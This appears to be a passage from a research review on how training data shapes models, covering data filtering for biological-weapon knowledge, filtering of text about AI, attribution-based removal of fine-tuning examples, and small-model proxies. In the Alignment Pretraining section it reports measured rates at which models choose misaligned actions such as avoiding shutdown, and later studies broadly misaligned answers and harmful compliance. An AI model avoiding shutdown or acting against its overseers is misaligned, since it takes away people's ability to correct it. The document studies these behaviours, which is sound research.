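O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two entries from a list of technical terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. The filtered model trained on a little of the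 remaining text more than once to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

The weak filter was the same in the first stage. In the second, a classifier checked the documents that the word list had flagged, and the filter removed only 5.0% of all documents. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier judged harmless, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. This second stage is close to a substitution with matched filler, although the model's full training still combines it with repetition.

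On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without reading the question. They also used a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without a list of options to compare. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that version, and they had no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

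A low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but doesn't show it. To find out which, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo methods that suppress knowledge after training. This is good evidence that the filtered models never learned most of the material. They could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering did not remove their ability to understand text about the subject.

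The choice of replacement text matters because replacing a document with a corrupted version can affect a model differently from removing it. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. They expected this to lower the filtered models' scores further, but it often raised them, perhaps because text that merely sounds like biology helps a model guess.

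O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attacks on the models several times, but the resulting error bars show variation between attacks, not between training runs.

### Text about how AIs behave

*Alignment Pretraining* used the same model size and amount of training to study the effect of text about AI. The researchers measured how often a model, when told that it is an AI assistant, chose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, over an acceptable one. Besides the models with added documents described earlier, they trained one on data with most discussion of AI removed. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the documents in pretraining and 7.9% in mid-training. They replaced these documents by resampling from the remaining text, so 453.5 billion of the filtered model's 500 billion pretraining tokens were unique.

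They also combined filtering with added documents about well-behaved AIs. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | No added documents | Documents about well-behaved AIs added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 4.2% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 13.8 points on its own and by 5.0 points when the model also had the positive documents. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, filtering lowered the rate from 40% to 22%.

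These comparisons handle the training budget differently, since the filtered model repeated text while the added documents made training 1% longer. The filter also removed ordinary writing about AI along with stories about evil machines, so the result doesn't show that negative portrayals were responsible. The filtered model's results moved away from 50%, which is what a model that knew little about AI would get by guessing.

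After the researchers shared an early version of the paper, one reader asked whether the positive documents had an effect because of their content or because they appeared early in training. He suggested giving the same documents to an ordinary model after pretraining. To partly address this question, the researchers added an experiment to the later version in which they trained an unfiltered model on another billion tokens after mid-training, half of them from the positive documents. After identical post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the documents throughout.

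So most of the benefit doesn't depend on early exposure. But the model with early exposure was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents and the other on 0.5 billion, so they differ in both timing and amount. To separate the two, the team could insert the same 500 million tokens at the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical runs, replacing ordinary text each time.

The results also depend on when the researchers test the model. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model worse before post-training, but afterwards it chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training.

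### When removing the top-ranked examples fails

Researchers can also use attribution scores to choose a narrower set of examples to remove. In 2026, one group tried this with the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 7B. They started from the model after mid-training, fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviours that became more common, such as refusing requests, using bold type and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random.

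Removing the top-ranked examples generally reduced the behaviours no more than removing random ones. Refusal was the main exception. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out many of the behaviours. Even stripping the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the use of bold, although one reader's quick replication found that removing them from the right examples did.

The researchers had also tried the ranking methods on an easier problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half of the mixture. Removing a random half lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%, while removing the half that a language model rated worst lowered it to zero. Removing the half chosen by EK-FAC, the influence method, lowered it only to 12.2%. EK-FAC's failure on the seven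 behaviours is therefore weak evidence about the data, because the method did little better than random removal even when the source was obvious.

The researchers and their readers discussed two main explanations. The behaviours might come from slight tendencies spread across nearly all the examples, so that no small set is responsible. Or mid-training, which already included conversations and worked solutions, might have taught the model to act like an assistant, and fine-tuning on almost anything makes it do so. When the researchers gave the mid-trained model the beginning of a fine-tuned model's answer, its continuation showed most of the behaviours, which supports the second explanation. The exception was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fine-tuning does seem to have taught that behaviour, but removing its top-ranked examples still didn't work.

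*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, had much more success with OLMo 2 7B. That model went through preference training, in which each example pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. Before this stage, the model refused certain harmful requests, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then ranked the training examples by how closely the difference between their two answers matched this difference.

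Removing the 30,000 top-ranked examples out of 378,000 and training again reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing random examples did. Many of the top-ranked examples had a harmful answer marked as accepted and a refusal marked as rejected. Swapping those labels reduced harmful answers by 78%. The swap is a substitution because it keeps the same text and the same number of examples. However, it compares training towards the behaviour with training against it, so it should have a larger effect than removal.

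Twenty language models had written the data, and Goodfire got the largest reduction, 84%, by dropping every example with an answer from any of four of them. If all 20 appeared equally often, this would remove about 37% of the examples, so the 84% isn't comparable with the 63% reduction from removing 8% of the examples.

The results of the two experiments are fairly consistent. Goodfire studied a behaviour that was new at that stage and that some examples directly rewarded. Refusal, the one clear success with Olmo 3, was also new in fine-tuning and easy to recognise in the data.

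### How redundancy protects a behaviour

Even a perfect ranking can fail if a model needs only a small part of the relevant data. Suppose 10,000 documents encourage a behaviour and the model shows it at a rate of n/(n + 100), where n is the number of those documents in training. The formula is invented, but later documents usually do add less than earlier ones, as they do here.

| Share of relevant documents removed | Documents left | Rate of the behaviour |
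|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 98% |
| 85% | 1,500 | 94% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |

Removing half the documents lowers the rate of the behaviour by one point. The behaviour would disappear if all of them were removed, but a team that removed only half might conclude that the documents don't matter.

Real filters also leave some of the targeted documents in the corpus. *DETER* (2026), which studies how to keep medical knowledge out of a model, reports that 15% of medical documents would pass its filter at the threshold that best balances missed documents against false alarms. It cites earlier work in which a model's predictions of text on a filtered subject improved quickly when even a few documents on that subject passed the filter. The researchers therefore used a stricter threshold, which removed 20% of all tokens in the corpus.

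O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for some targets than others because the training data covers some targets more redundantly. Precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so a filter can catch nearly all of those documents. A tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile their result with studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models *less* robust.

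### Broad ablations and narrow swaps

A broad ablation can detect effects that are too diffuse to measure by swapping individual documents. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed about 46.5 billion tokens from pretraining. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the 13.8-point effect would average about 0.0000003 points per document. No document-level experiment could measure an effect that small, and adding up thousands of noisy estimates wouldn't help much.

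Each comparison requires a full training run. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor. Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten narrower experiments, on a smaller model, took about 2,900 hours in total. *Alignment Pretraining* lacked the budget to repeat runs with other seeds, so its error bars reflect only variation between prompt wordings.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora with three seeds each. At a billion parameters, benchmark accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. If misalignment rates varied that much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The 13.8-point effect of filtering is almost five times that, so it is probably real. The 6-point increase from documents about misaligned AIs is only about twice that, so it is much less convincing.

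An ablation also does not show which property of the removed text mattered. Editing only one property in each document could show whether that property did. Such a narrow swap is therefore better than a broad ablation for finding out why a class of data matters, though the ablation is a good way to find out whether it matters at all.

### When a small model is a fair proxy

Smaller models take less compute to train, which makes it practical to repeat ablations. *DataDecide* covers 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Some of its corpora are versions of Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, with either code or Reddit text removed. The models trained on at most 100 billion tokens, so Dolma had enough unused text to replace what was removed, which makes these ablations substitutions.

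Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would give the better billion-parameter model for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors probably fall mostly on pairs with similar results, which is a problem for ablations because removing a single source often has a small effect. Fitting a trend to models of several sizes didn't predict any better for the same compute.

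How well small models predict the results of larger ones depends heavily on the outcome measured. They predicted results well on ARC Easy, a test of school science, but hardly at all on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On several tests, the probability of the correct answer predicted results better than accuracy did, because it can improve before a small model starts to answer correctly. With such measures, models using 0.01% of the compute predicted the better corpus more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks. This is consistent with the strong correlations between model sizes that Khaddaj and colleagues found for large changes in data.

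Small models are a poor guide when the effect grows with model size. Longpre and colleagues tested models on text from different years than their training data. For each year of difference, performance fell by an average of 0.41 points with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.08 points with 20 million. At the smaller size, performance had almost no correlation with the gap in years. A team that tested only the smaller model would have concluded that the age of the data doesn't matter.

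Filtering also has a stronger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models whose compute or size spanned two orders of magnitude. For the largest model, filtering individual tokens meant that reaching the same performance on medical text would take about 7,000 times as much compute as without filtering. The increase was smaller for smaller models, so an ablation on a small model would have shown the correct direction of the effect but understated its size.

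Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that minor changes to the training settings of small runs can change which dataset appears better, reversing the sign of the estimated difference. The best settings depend on the data, so using the same settings for every dataset can favour the datasets they suit. The paper recommends a lower learning rate for small runs, which made comparisons across 23 datasets much more reliable.
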